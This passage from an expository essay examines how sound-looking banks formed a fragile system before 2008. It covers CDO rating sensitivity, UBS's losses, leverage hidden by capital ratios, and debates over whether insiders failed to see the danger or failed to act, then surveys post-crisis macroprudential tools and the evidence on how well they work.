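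To see how sensitive such ratings were, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and paid half its face value if it did. The economists set the default correlation at 0.2 within each pool and at zero between pools. The middle tranche of each pool, which bore losses between 6% and 12%, qualified for BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The economists then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. Every tranche of the new pool above the first 6% of losses qualified for AAA, the highest rating.

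Raising the correlation within the pools from 0.2 to 0.6 did not change how often the bonds defaulted or their expected payoff. But the middle tranche of the second-round CDO lost a quarter of its expected payoff, and its rating fell from AAA to C. Keeping the correlation at 0.2 and raising the default probability from 5% to 10% halved that tranche's expected payoff, while the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of theirs.

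The economists chose their numbers to resemble typical securities, not to reproduce a particular market. If anything, their simulation understated the risk of the second-round CDOs, because it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. In fact, American mortgages in different pools all depended to some extent on house prices.

Rating agencies had long experience with the bonds of single companies, which they could assess without asking whether other companies would default at the same time. They had much less experience with subprime mortgages, because large-scale subprime lending was new. According to Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, the rating agency Fitch said on a conference call in March 2007 that its model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for the previous fifty years. Fitch's staff said the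 model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, and that the damage might reach securities rated AA or AAA. In 2007 another agency, Moody's, downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs made from mortgages and other consumer debt.

Even accurate ratings would not have shown supervisors whether banks were likely to lose money at the same time. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches with catastrophe bonds, which stop paying if, say, a hurricane strikes. The two can have the same chance of default and the same rating. But a hurricane can strike in good or bad economic times, whereas losses on a large pool of loans usually reach the senior tranche only in a severe slump. Banks that hold bonds tied to different hurricanes will therefore seldom lose money in the same year, while banks that hold senior tranches of different mortgage pools probably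 will.

The capital rules made these securities more attractive. Banks had to hold only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, so a small yield advantage could draw many banks into the same kind of investment.

Spreading credit risk limits the harm from any one borrower's bad luck. If a bank sells a company loan to a hundred investors, the company's default costs each of them little. But selling loans only changes who bears the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices, and banks kept much of that risk by holding senior tranches. Officials still often regarded the growth of this market as a source of safety. In 2006 the IMF said that the spreading of credit risk had made the financial system more resilient.

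Research on links between banks was also reassuring. According to *Default Cascades* (2012), stress-test studies before the crisis typically found that the default of a single institution would not set off a chain of other defaults. Even if that was correct, many banks could still fail because they held similar securities.

### UBS and its safest securities

In April 2008, the Swiss bank UBS gave shareholders an account of its losses. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the main conclusions after a separate investigation. UBS had built collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold tranches of them to investors. It kept the safest tranches, known as super senior, because they paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. When the crisis began, it held $50 billion of them.

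Because its super senior CDOs had AAA ratings, UBS assumed that they added nothing to its VaR and left them out of key internal risk reports. It also left out positions it considered hedged, although some of the hedges covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of the position's value. On a $10 billion holding, such a hedge would pay at most $200 million to $400 million. UBS wrote down about $21.7 billion on super senior CDOs, roughly half of its $42.8 billion in total write-downs through mid-2008.

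UBS approved individual CDOs, and many of the hedges, one deal at a time. The Commission thought that if UBS had reviewed the hedges together as a new line of business, it might have set a limit on the total. Most of its business lines had no such limit, and senior managers never received a concise overview of all the bank's subprime positions. Even within a single bank, managers who checked each deal could miss the total exposure.

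UBS's stress tests did not correct the error. According to the press account *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, both the tests and the VaR model relied on data from five years of "relatively positive growth." The Commission found that UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. In 2008 the bank stopped including American mortgages in its daily VaR, explaining that VaR was not "an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions," as quoted in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*.

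UBS is an imperfect example of Wagner's argument because the banks in Wagner's model know their own risks, and UBS did not. In August 2007 it had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of exposure to the American mortgage market, against 66.1 billion in positions that would gain if the market fell. UBS could have discovered this exposure by adding up its own holdings, without knowing anything about its competitors. The Commission found that the bank had violated the requirement of proper business conduct.

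But UBS also misjudged how easily it could sell its super senior CDOs, which it could not have learned from its own books. The traders who held the $50 billion of these CDOs were convinced that they could sell them at short notice if necessary. Yet toward the end of the boom, the CDO business worked only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep these tranches. If these banks all needed to sell, they could hardly expect to sell to one another. According to the Commission, virtually all other market participants made the same errors in assessing subprime risk, and supervisors also failed to recognize the danger in time.

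### Why risk looks lowest near the peak of a boom

Crockett warned in 2000 that indicators of risk tend to be lowest at or near the peak of a boom, when risk turns out, in hindsight, to have been highest. At that point, asset prices are high, lenders charge risky borrowers little extra, and banks set aside little money for losses. Crockett suggested thinking of risk as building up in good times and materializing in recessions.

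Suppose a bank makes a mortgage loan of 90 on a house worth 100, and the borrower then loses their job. If the house has risen to 120, the borrower can sell it and repay the loan, and the bank records no loss. If it has fallen to 75, the bank loses at least 15. A bank that relies on records from years of rising prices will find few losses, even if it has been lending to people who cannot afford their payments.

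Those records also make defaults look less correlated than they are. While house prices rise, the few borrowers who default mostly have personal troubles, such as illness or divorce. When prices fall across the country, many borrowers can no longer sell their houses for enough to repay their loans, and many default at the same time. The bank will therefore tend to underestimate ρ, the part of the variance formula that diversification cannot reduce.

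William White, another BIS official, described similar flaws in credit ratings and banks' models in his 2004 speech *Making macroprudential concerns operational*. He explained that rating agencies reacted more when losses appeared than while risks were building up. Banks' own ratings of borrowers improved in good times, presumably because banks looked only a short way ahead and assumed that recent default rates would continue. Many credit models relied on share prices and on the extra interest that risky borrowers paid, and excessive optimism distorts both.

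White also noted that the usual methods left out a link between how often borrowers default and how much lenders lose when they do. Suppose that in good years 2% of loans default and the bank loses 40% of each, while in equally common bad years 6% default and it loses 60% of each. The expected losses are 0.8% and 3.6% of the total lent, an average of 2.2%. A bank that averages the default rate and the loss per default separately gets 4% × 50%, or 2%. That estimate is about a tenth below its average loss and more than 40% below its loss in a bad year.

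Comparing banks with one another does not solve the problem. Crockett thought that lenders and markets were reasonably good at judging which borrowers were riskier than others, but considerably worse at judging the risk that all borrowers shared. Supervisors who look for a bank that differs from its peers are assuming that the average bank is behaving sensibly, so they would not notice if every bank had lent too much against houses.

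Stress tests could in principle fill the gap, since a bank can test itself against a fall in house prices that has never happened. White observed that the tests at large institutions commonly showed them to be well prepared for most individual shocks. But the tests rarely included the case where other major institutions, some of them weaker, had the same exposures and reacted at the same time.

Economy-wide data nevertheless contained some warning signs. White cited research by Borio and another BIS economist, Philip Lowe, who found that banking crises in industrial countries tended to follow long periods of unusually rapid growth in some combination of credit, asset prices and investment. Their method used only information available at the time and gave relatively few false alarms. Most of the credit models White reviewed included no such economy-wide data.

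## Whether the banks were sound, and whether they failed to see or failed to act

Crockett worried about banks that look healthy when supervisors examine them separately, and the models of forced selling and shared exposure mostly start with such banks too. The 2008 crisis only partly fits that picture. The large banks generally met the capital rules, but the rules let many of them hold very little capital for their size. People also disagree about whether bankers and officials failed to see the danger, or saw it and carried on.

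### What the capital ratios hid

Unlike the Basel capital ratio, plain leverage counts every asset in full, whatever its risk weight. One formula connects them:

leverage = 1 ÷ (capital ratio × average risk weight)

Three banks can therefore report the same capital ratio while one has four times the leverage of another.

| Capital ratio | Average risk weight | Leverage | Loss that wipes out the capital |
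|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 12.5 | 8% of assets |
| 8% | 50% | 25 | 4% of assets |
| 8% | 25% | 50 | 2% of assets |

The bank in the last row can sustain its leverage if the risk weights correctly rate its assets as safer. Otherwise, even a small loss on those assets could wipe out its capital.

King, then governor of the Bank of England, said in his speech *Banking from Bagehot to Basel and back again* that some banks in the United States, Britain and continental Europe had leverage close to 50 or more just before the crisis. Northern Rock was one of them. Bear Stearns was also highly leveraged, but its regulator said it had met its capital requirements.

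American banks as a group had more capital. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 98 of them, mostly large. At the end of 2006, their Tier 1 ratio, which counts only core capital, averaged 9.7%. Even the lowest, 5.73%, was well above the required 4%. Their tangible common equity, a stricter measure of the owners' money, averaged 6.7% of tangible assets, or leverage of about 15. Two years later, other companies had bought 12 of the 95 banks with complete data, and stock exchanges had delisted another 6.

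In *Capital Discipline*, Haldane (2011), who was responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, tested whether official capital ratios distinguished strong banks from weak ones. He compared 33 large international banks, grouped by whether governments had to support them in the crisis. Before Lehman's bankruptcy, both groups reported nearly the same Tier 1 ratios, and the banks that later needed support looked slightly stronger, if anything. To illustrate, Haldane treated a ratio below 8% as a warning. This rule missed about 43% of the banks that got into trouble and gave a false alarm for half of the others, so it was about as accurate as a coin toss.

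Share prices were a better guide. Over the two years before Lehman failed, the ratio of shares' market value to total assets averaged about 5 percentage points lower at the supported banks than at the other banks. But the supported banks' ratio began to fall only in April 2007, the month New Century went bankrupt. By then the banks already held their mortgage securities.

The official ratios were informative for at least one group of banks. Among the American deposit-taking banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, those with higher Tier 1 ratios at the end of 2006 had better share returns during the crisis.

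The ratios relied on complicated models that outsiders could hardly check. Haldane estimated that a large bank needed fewer than ten calculations to work out its ratio under Basel I and more than 200 million under Basel II. Using two large banks' own models of their mortgage lending, he calculated that if borrowers were one risk class worse than the banks thought, the true capital ratio could be as much as 35% below the reported one, so a reported 8% could really be 5.2%. In 2009 Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio of 64 exposures. Their answers differed by around 150% for exposures to companies and by up to 280% for exposures to governments. In the crisis, British banks' trading losses were up to six times the capital they had held against them.

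British regulators concentrated on the risk-weighted ratio, according to the Bank of England's *Crisis and crash lessons for regulation*. By that ratio, the major banks seemed to have a much smaller problem than their leverage suggested.

The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in their book *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that the rules were too weak. They proposed that owners should fund 20% to 30% of a bank's total assets, which would limit leverage to about 3 to 5. Bankers object that capital is expensive and that borrowers would pay more for loans. Admati and Hellwig reply that shareholders demand high returns partly because high leverage makes bank shares so risky. Borrowing also looks cheap to banks because interest is tax-deductible and lenders expect governments to protect them, but taxpayers bear the cost of both.

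This rule applies to individual banks, but it would also protect the system, because banks with low leverage have to sell much less when prices fall. Regulators could apply it without knowing what all the banks together hold, but they would need to know that to tell whether 20% was enough.

The crisis was therefore partly a failure of microprudential regulation. It shows that a financial system can be in danger even when every bank has passed its examination, but it is not a clear case of sound banks forming a dangerous system.

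### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The rules alone do not explain why so few people acted on the danger during the boom. Banks were free to hold more capital than the minimum, and governments could have raised that minimum. The usual explanations are that people lacked information about the total risk, that they had an incentive to ignore it, or that those who saw it had no authority to act. Each explanation predicts different evidence and suggests a different remedy.

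| Explanation | What we should find | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Insiders did not expect the crash and lost their own money in it | Figures on what all banks held together |
| Incentive | Insiders protected themselves, or came out ahead despite the crash | Making risk costly for those who took it |
| Authority | People warned of the danger but could not act on it | A body with the power and duty to act |

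The explanations can all be partly true. The difference between failing to see a risk and failing to act on it matters for AI too, because information about the combined effect of many tasks would help only a system that would act on it.

### Did the insiders know?

When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, invited economists, officials, bankers and others to discuss her question in June 2009. Besley and Hennessy (2009) then sent her a summary of the discussion, *The Global Financial Crisis*.

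"Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit," Besley and Hennessy wrote, but people failed to see how their work added up. One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, yet risk calculations mostly covered separate parts of financial activity, and the people doing them often lost sight of the whole. Besley and Hennessy called this principally "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

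This is the information explanation, but their letter also supports the other two. It mentions bankers' large bonuses, governments' high tax revenues and public pressure for lighter regulation. It acknowledges that many people foresaw a crisis, though not its exact form or timing, and that no single authority was responsible for the combined problem. The participants included senior people from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA, and a failure of imagination was a fairly gentle verdict on them. The Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) called that verdict "tendentious" and blamed an arrogant and narrow-minded economics profession. Besley and Hennessy also thought that people may have been right to consider the individual risks small, which is hard to reconcile with Haldane's figures on trading losses.

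What people say after a crisis is weak evidence of what they believed before it. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked instead at what people in the mortgage business did with their own money. If these people knew that house prices were about to crash, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more.

The economists took the names of 400 people, mostly mid-level managers, from the registration list of a 2006 industry conference on securitization, the business of turning loans into securities. They compared this group with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses, while the lawyers matched the managers in age and location. The economists used public property records to trace the homes each person bought and sold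 from 2000 to 2010.

The managers did not sell early. In 2005, near the peak, they sold 2.4 homes for every 100 homeowners in the group without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also bought more second or more expensive homes that year, at 12.1 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the economists found that the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been chance.

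The managers' trades also turned out badly. All three groups would have done better if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, but trading reduced the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'. Within the securitization business, people at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than people at firms that bought them. We would expect the opposite if the issuers had known that house prices were about to collapse.

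The managers did sell more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008. The difference was concentrated among people who had lost their jobs, so it may not mean that some managers saw the crash coming at the last moment. The economists could not see the managers' other investments, so they could not rule out that some had bet against housing elsewhere, although there were few practical ways to do so.

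The study is good evidence that these managers did not expect a general housing crash, but weaker evidence about the quality of the loans they sold. A manager could believe that a house in New York was a good investment while knowing that the borrowers in a subprime pool could not repay. In some emails disclosed in lawsuits, people who put together mortgage securities called them garbage.

The study also doesn't show that the managers lacked data. They knew more about mortgages than almost anyone, and house prices were public. Cheng and colleagues point out that poorly designed pay can distort what people believe, and their tests can't show why the managers were unaware. The information explanation therefore accounts well for what these managers believed, but it is weaker as a claim that nobody could have known about the housing boom. A bank could not see, however, how much its competitors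 held or how soon they would have to sell.

### Did banks gain by going on?

In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," and that Citigroup was still dancing. People often quote this as a confession that bankers knew the boom would end badly and carried on because they feared falling behind their rivals.

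Prince did expect the music to stop, but he was explaining why Citigroup was still lending for company takeovers by private equity firms. According to Time magazine's report of the interview, he thought so much money was available that the trouble in subprime mortgages would not end the boom. So the remark is evidence of competitive pressure, but also of a serious misjudgment.

Economists have shown how a bank could gain from taking the same risks as other banks, even if it understood those risks perfectly. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) summarizes a 2007 model by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer in which the government rescues banks only if they fail together. If only one bank fails, the surviving bank can profit by buying it.

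Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing. A rescue is worth *R* to a bank's owners, and the chance to buy a failed competitor is worth *B*. If the banks hold unrelated assets, there is a 1% chance that both fail and are rescued, and a 9% chance that a given bank survives and can buy the other. Each bank's expected gain is then 0.01*R* + 0.09*B*. If they hold the same assets, either both fail or neither does, so each bank's expected gain is 0.10*R*. The banks will prefer the same assets whenever *R* is greater than *B*.

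In Wagner's model, banks become alike as a side effect of making themselves safer, but here they do so deliberately because they are better off failing together than alone. Publishing their combined holdings would not discourage this and might help them match one another.

Farhi and Tirole's own model concerns short-term borrowing. A government can help struggling banks by lowering interest rates, but this affects the whole economy, and some of the cost is the same however few banks need help. Suppose the policy costs the public 10 and the rescue of each bank is worth 2. The government will act only if more than five banks are in trouble. When few banks depend on short-term debt, a bank that does so risks getting no help. But when many do, each can expect help, and a cautious bank gives up profit for nothing. Breaking up large banks would not solve this problem, because the government responds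 to how many banks are in trouble at once, not to the size of any one bank.

If some banks borrow short-term because they underestimate the danger, they make a general rescue more likely, which gives better-informed banks a reason to borrow short-term too. The incentive explanation therefore does not require every bank to have understood the risks.

These models show that such behavior could be rational, not that bankers behaved this way. Banks did depend heavily on short-term money. In January 2007, off-balance-sheet funds that Citibank had promised to support had short-term debt equal to 77% of the bank's equity. For the Dutch bank ABN Amro, the figure was 201%. Governments also did intervene on a huge scale. But these facts are also consistent with banks expecting no crisis and never thinking about a rescue. Farhi and Tirole quote Prince's remark to illustrate their argument, although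 he was not talking about a rescue.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested whether chief executives knowingly took risks at their shareholders' expense. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive in their sample held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times their total pay for that year. If they had seen the crash coming, they could have sold. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares in 2007 or 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had used contracts to protect against a fall in the bank's share price. The average chief executive lost about $31 million on shares, and the median lost about $5 million.

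Chief executives with larger stakes in their banks did not run safer banks. On average, a bank's share return during the crisis was 9.6 percentage points lower when its chief executive's stake was one standard deviation larger. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these chief executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, dispute the view that executives lost everything with their banks. They calculate that from 2000 to 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman about $1 billion. These sums were much larger than the value of the shares the executives had held in 2000, so they came out well ahead even though their firms collapsed.

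Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, reached a similar conclusion about the 14 largest American financial institutions. They found that chief executives were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them, according to *Another CEO scandal* in the Canadian magazine Maclean's. This ratio is weak evidence of what the executives expected, because banks gave them shares as part of their pay and they had no need to buy more.

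The two sides mostly measure different things. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start near the peak and look at who lost money in the crash, while Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 and look at who gained over the whole period. An executive who took out $70 million during the boom and then lost $30 million on the remaining shares would fit both accounts. The large losses suggest that most chief executives did not expect the crash. But they had already taken money out, so their pay could still have encouraged them to take too much risk.

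Even perfect agreement between executives and shareholders would not refute Farhi and Tirole's argument, because in their model banks serve their own investors very well and leave the public to cover part of the losses. So the evidence counts against the idea that bank chiefs knew about the coming crash and planned to escape it, but not against the idea that their banks profited from risks whose full cost they would not bear. That second idea is plausible, but nobody has shown how much such risk-taking contributed to the crisis.

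### Warnings without the power to act

Some officials warned of the danger well before 2007. Borio called for a macroprudential framework in a BIS working paper in 2003, and White said in an October 2004 speech that lenders tend to build up common exposures during booms. He also warned supervisors about the fallacy of composition.

White thought supervisors were poorly placed to act on such warnings. In most countries they had no power to tighten the rules to protect the whole system, and getting that power would probably take a long political fight. Accountants and tax authorities already strongly opposed letting banks set money aside for expected future losses. Most supervisors had trained as lawyers or accountants and were used to judging single institutions. White was especially worried that each agency might recognize the problem but think another agency should deal with it.

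Two years later Malcolm Knight, Crockett's successor at the BIS, spoke to the conference of banking supervisors that Crockett had addressed in 2000. In the speech, *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (Knight, 2006), he mentioned rapidly growing household debt and the surge in house prices around the world. He explained that many supervisors had a legal duty to protect depositors, so they focused on individual banks. He said a country that tightened its rules might also put its own banks at a disadvantage against branches of foreign banks. And he thought measures against a boom would be unpopular because people would not want it to end.

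The BIS could warn banks but had no authority over them. Its warnings were also fairly general, and neither White nor Knight predicted when a crisis would come or which banks would fail. Knight even reported considerable progress and praised Basel II for encouraging better risk management. Both men understood the kind of danger that led to the 2008 crisis, but it would be an exaggeration to say they foresaw it.

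The lack of power also varied by country. White recalled that twenty or thirty years earlier, rich countries had commonly used tools such as limits on loan size relative to property value, and that Hong Kong and Singapore had used them more recently. According to Knight, several authorities in Asia and Europe had tightened their rules on lending, reserves for losses or capital by 2006 because of rapid credit growth. In the United States, the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 had given the Federal Reserve the power to ban unfair mortgage practices, but the Fed did not issue broad rules on subprime lending under the act until July 2008.

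In Britain, the authorities seem to have neglected the problem more than they lacked the power to deal with it. According to a critical description quoted in a second letter to the Queen by Besley and Hennessy, the FSA had spent much of the decade on how firms conducted their business, the Bank of England had concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability, and the Treasury, which was supposed to bring everything together, had failed to spot the risks. The authority explanation is therefore stronger as a claim that nobody had a clear duty to watch the whole system than as a claim that officials saw the danger clearly and the law prevented them from acting.

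Even a body with the duty and power to act would have had to rely on uncertain evidence. In 2006 Knight pointed out that the apparent excesses in credit and asset prices had lasted for some time without collapsing. This could mean that they were not excesses or that the danger was still growing, and the available tools were not reliable enough to show which. White had suggested that in such cases officials should try above all to avoid the worst outcomes instead of waiting until they were sure.

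## What regulation of the whole financial system does, and how well it has worked

White and Knight could only give warnings. After 2008, governments set up bodies with a duty to watch the whole financial system and gave regulators new tools to protect it. Regulators can now make banks hold more capital during a boom, and require extra capital from banks whose failure would badly hurt others. They can also limit how much households borrow and bring companies that are not banks under bank-style supervision.

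### Capital that rises in a boom

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good years and can use in bad ones. *Macroprudential Policy, Leverage, and Bailouts* (Malz, 2019) explains that Basel III lets each country's authority set the buffer between 0 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is added to the 7% that banks must always hold in common equity, which is roughly shareholders' money plus retained profits.

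The Basel Committee's guide for setting the buffer starts with total lending to households and companies as a percentage of GDP. The difference between this ratio and its long-term trend is the credit-to-GDP gap. The guide suggests no buffer for a gap of up to 2 percentage points and the full 2.5% for a gap of 10 or more. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 400 then needs capital of 33 instead of 28. Suppose it has exactly 33 and loses 5 in a slump. If the requirement stayed at 8.25%, the remaining 28 would support risk-weighted assets of only 339, so the bank would have to cut its lending or sell assets. If the authority cuts the buffer to zero, 28 is enough to support assets of 400 and the bank does not have to shrink. This weakens the selling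 spiral, because banks no longer have to restore their ratios all at once.

But the guide can mislead. If GDP falls by 5% while lending stays the same, the ratio in the example rises from 150% to 158%, and the formula implies that banks need more capital in the middle of a recession. Authorities are therefore supposed to use judgment as well. A long boom also raises the trend. Malz points out that American debt rose from 163% of GDP in 1980 to 382% in 2009 and was still about 350% a decade later. The gap was nevertheless negative by then.

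The Federal Reserve introduced the buffer in 2016 and still had it at zero when Malz wrote. Only a few countries had set it above zero, which Malz found odd because the buffer is meant to be raised in good years.

### Charging a bank for the harm it could do to others

The largest international banks must also hold extra capital because their failure would do the most damage. The Basel Committee scores each bank on its size, its links to other financial institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business abroad. In each category, the score depends on the bank's share of the total for the world's largest banks. A bank with a 4% share in every category scores 400, which means a surcharge of 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The lowest surcharge is 1%, and the highest the Committee has assigned so far is 2.5%.

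Because the scores are shares of a total, they do not change if every large bank doubles its derivatives business. They also do not measure whether banks hold the same assets, so they miss Borio's case of many small banks with similar exposures.

The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier developed a measure that comes closer to what Crockett had in mind when he compared the financial system to a portfolio. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole system on the condition that one bank is in a given state. For a bank that has just lost an amount equal to its own 99% VaR, CoVaR is the number that satisfies

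Pr(system's loss ≥ CoVaR, given that the bank's loss = its VaR) = 1%

To find out how much worse things look when the bank is in trouble, Adrian and Brunnermeier subtract the CoVaR for an ordinary day:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (bank in distress) − CoVaR (bank at its median result)

Suppose two banks are equally risky by their own VaR.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own VaR | 8% | 8% |
| System's VaR when the bank has a median result | 5% | 5% |
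| System's VaR when the bank is in distress | 9% | 5.8% |
| ΔCoVaR | 4 points | 0.8 points |

A regulator could set a capital surcharge at, say, half of ΔCoVaR. Bank A would then have to hold an extra 2% of capital and Bank B an extra 0.4%, although an examiner who looked only at each bank's own VaR would treat them alike. Adrian and Brunnermeier found empirically that a bank's VaR is only loosely linked to its ΔCoVaR. Their measure also captures the risk from small banks that act alike. If a large bank split into ten identical small ones, each would have the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original bank, because all ten would get into trouble together.

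Basing a charge on ΔCoVaR has two problems. The measure shows that a bank and the system do badly together, but not whether the bank causes the system's losses or just owns the same assets as everyone else. Estimates from market prices also understate risk in a boom. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore forecast ΔCoVaR from features such as leverage, size and dependence on short-term borrowing. Their forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that banks showed in the crisis. This is useful, but a bank could reasonably object to a charge based on a forecast that misses so much. The Basel Committee uses the simpler scores instead.

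### Stress tests and mortgage limits

In a joint stress test, regulators apply the same hypothetical disaster to many banks. The Federal Reserve assumes a severe recession, with sharp falls in house and share prices, and estimates each large bank's losses over nine quarters. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test, that 3.5-point fall largely determines how much capital it must hold above the minimum. White complained that banks tested themselves without asking what would happen to others with the same exposures. Joint testing partly addresses this, because the Federal Reserve can add up the losses across banks.

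But adding up losses does not show how banks would react to them. *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) calls the American test a partial equilibrium analysis, meaning it examines each bank while holding everyone else's behavior fixed. The test leaves out the selling spiral and the lender who stops renewing loans.

The Bank of England has tried to include such reactions. In an exercise finished in 2024, it described the same market shock to about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms and asked how each would respond. It then worked out the combined effect of their answers and asked again. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks through repos than the banks planned to lend, which no firm could have discovered from its own plans. But the exercise was exploratory, and the Bank did not use it to set any firm's capital requirement.

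Mortgage limits apply to borrowers. A loan-to-value limit of 80% means that a household can borrow at most 160,000 to buy a house worth 200,000, so the price can fall by a fifth before the lender is exposed to a loss. If the price rises to 240,000, the next buyer can borrow 192,000. The limit lets loans grow as fast as prices, which is why many countries also limit loans or repayments relative to the borrower's income. According to CETEx's *Energy efficiency and borrower based measures* (2026), 72 countries had loan-to-value limits at the end of 2023, and 61 limited debt payments relative to income.

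Borrowers can get around a single limit. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites studies of countries where loan-to-value limits led people to take out unsecured loans or repay over a longer period. It recommends using several limits together.

### Who can order and who can only advise

Three of the new bodies have the task of looking at the whole system, but their powers differ greatly.

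| Body | What it can order | What it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (United States) | Federal Reserve supervision of a particular non-bank company | New rules by banking, securities and other regulators |
| Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England | The countercyclical buffer, leverage requirements and some mortgage limits | Most other measures, including those for pension funds |
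| European Systemic Risk Board (European Union) | Nothing | Action by national and EU authorities, which must act or explain why not |

The Treasury Secretary chairs the American council, and most of its other voting members run regulatory agencies. Its strongest power is designation, which places a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council explains in the Federal Register (2026) that two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, can designate a company whose distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Congress had in mind companies like the insurer AIG, which needed rescuing in 2008.

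The Council designated AIG and three other companies in 2013 and 2014. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a federal court overturned its designation, partly because the Council had not considered the cost to the company. The Council released the last of the four in 2018 and has designated no such company since.

The inspectors general who oversee the Council's member agencies reviewed the period from December 2019 to July 2024 in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The committee responsible for designations was supposed to meet every quarter but did not meet once during that time. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Two other committees met regularly to look for threats, and member agencies told the auditors that the Council could do its job without the designations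 committee. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the committee's charter. So the Council kept monitoring the system in those years but did not use its main power to compel anyone.

### Effects on credit and house prices

Financial crises are too rare for researchers to count how many the new tools have prevented, so most studies look at credit and house prices instead. The tools' effect on these is also hard to measure, because authorities tend to tighten when lending is already growing fast. Suppose mortgage lending grew by 12% in countries that had just tightened their limits and by an average of 6% elsewhere. Tightening may still have slowed lending. If lending grew by 15% in countries that had equally strong booms but did not tighten, the limits probably reduced growth by about 3 points.

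In *Digging Deeper*, Alam, Alter and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison using a database that covers 134 countries from 1990 onward. They adjusted for how likely each country was to tighten its loan-to-value limit at the time. Tighter limits reduced household credit by an economically significant amount, but large changes had a smaller effect per point of tightening. Malz had objected that a count of measures is a poor guide to their impact because it treats a tiny change like a drastic one. Alam and colleagues avoided this problem for loan-to-value limits by recording how tight each limit was.

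The broadest evidence comes from *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020), which combines more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, the tools had a statistically significant effect on credit, though its size varied considerably from tool to tool. The effects on house prices were weaker and less precisely estimated. The paper also reports leakages, where borrowing moves to places the rules do not reach.

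A newer review by the ECB (2026) confirms that the tools slow household credit more clearly than house prices, and that tightening has more visible effects than loosening. It also warns about studies of a single tool. If a country tightens three rules in the same year, three studies could each attribute the whole effect to a different rule.

Bilolov and Davis (2024) report better results for house prices in *Macroprudential Policy, Cyclical Volatility And Banking Sector Resilience*. In 36 OECD countries between 1990 and 2023, they found that capital requirements and mortgage limits both curbed excessive credit growth and stabilized house prices. This one study does not outweigh the 58 studies with less favorable results, but it covers richer countries and more recent years.

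Slower credit growth is only an indirect sign of safety. It matters because banking crises tend to follow booms, as Borio and Lowe found. Some studies look beyond credit growth to the wider economy. *Stylised facts on the effectiveness of macroprudential policy*, a summary published by SUERF, a European forum for central bankers and economists, describes work by Fernández-Gallardo and colleagues (2023) on advanced economies. They found that tighter policy makes very bad years for GDP less likely by making extreme credit booms rarer.

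The limits also keep some people from buying a home or borrowing to renovate one. Banerjee, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), from the BIS and seven central banks, set out to compare the benefits and drawbacks of income-based mortgage limits because there was still relatively little evidence on either.

### Three shocks since 2020

When the pandemic spread in March 2020, investors rushed for cash and sold even US government bonds, which are normally among the easiest assets to sell. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy these bonds had to sell too, and other investors pulled their money out of money market funds. The Federal Reserve bought hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds within weeks and lent to support the money market funds.

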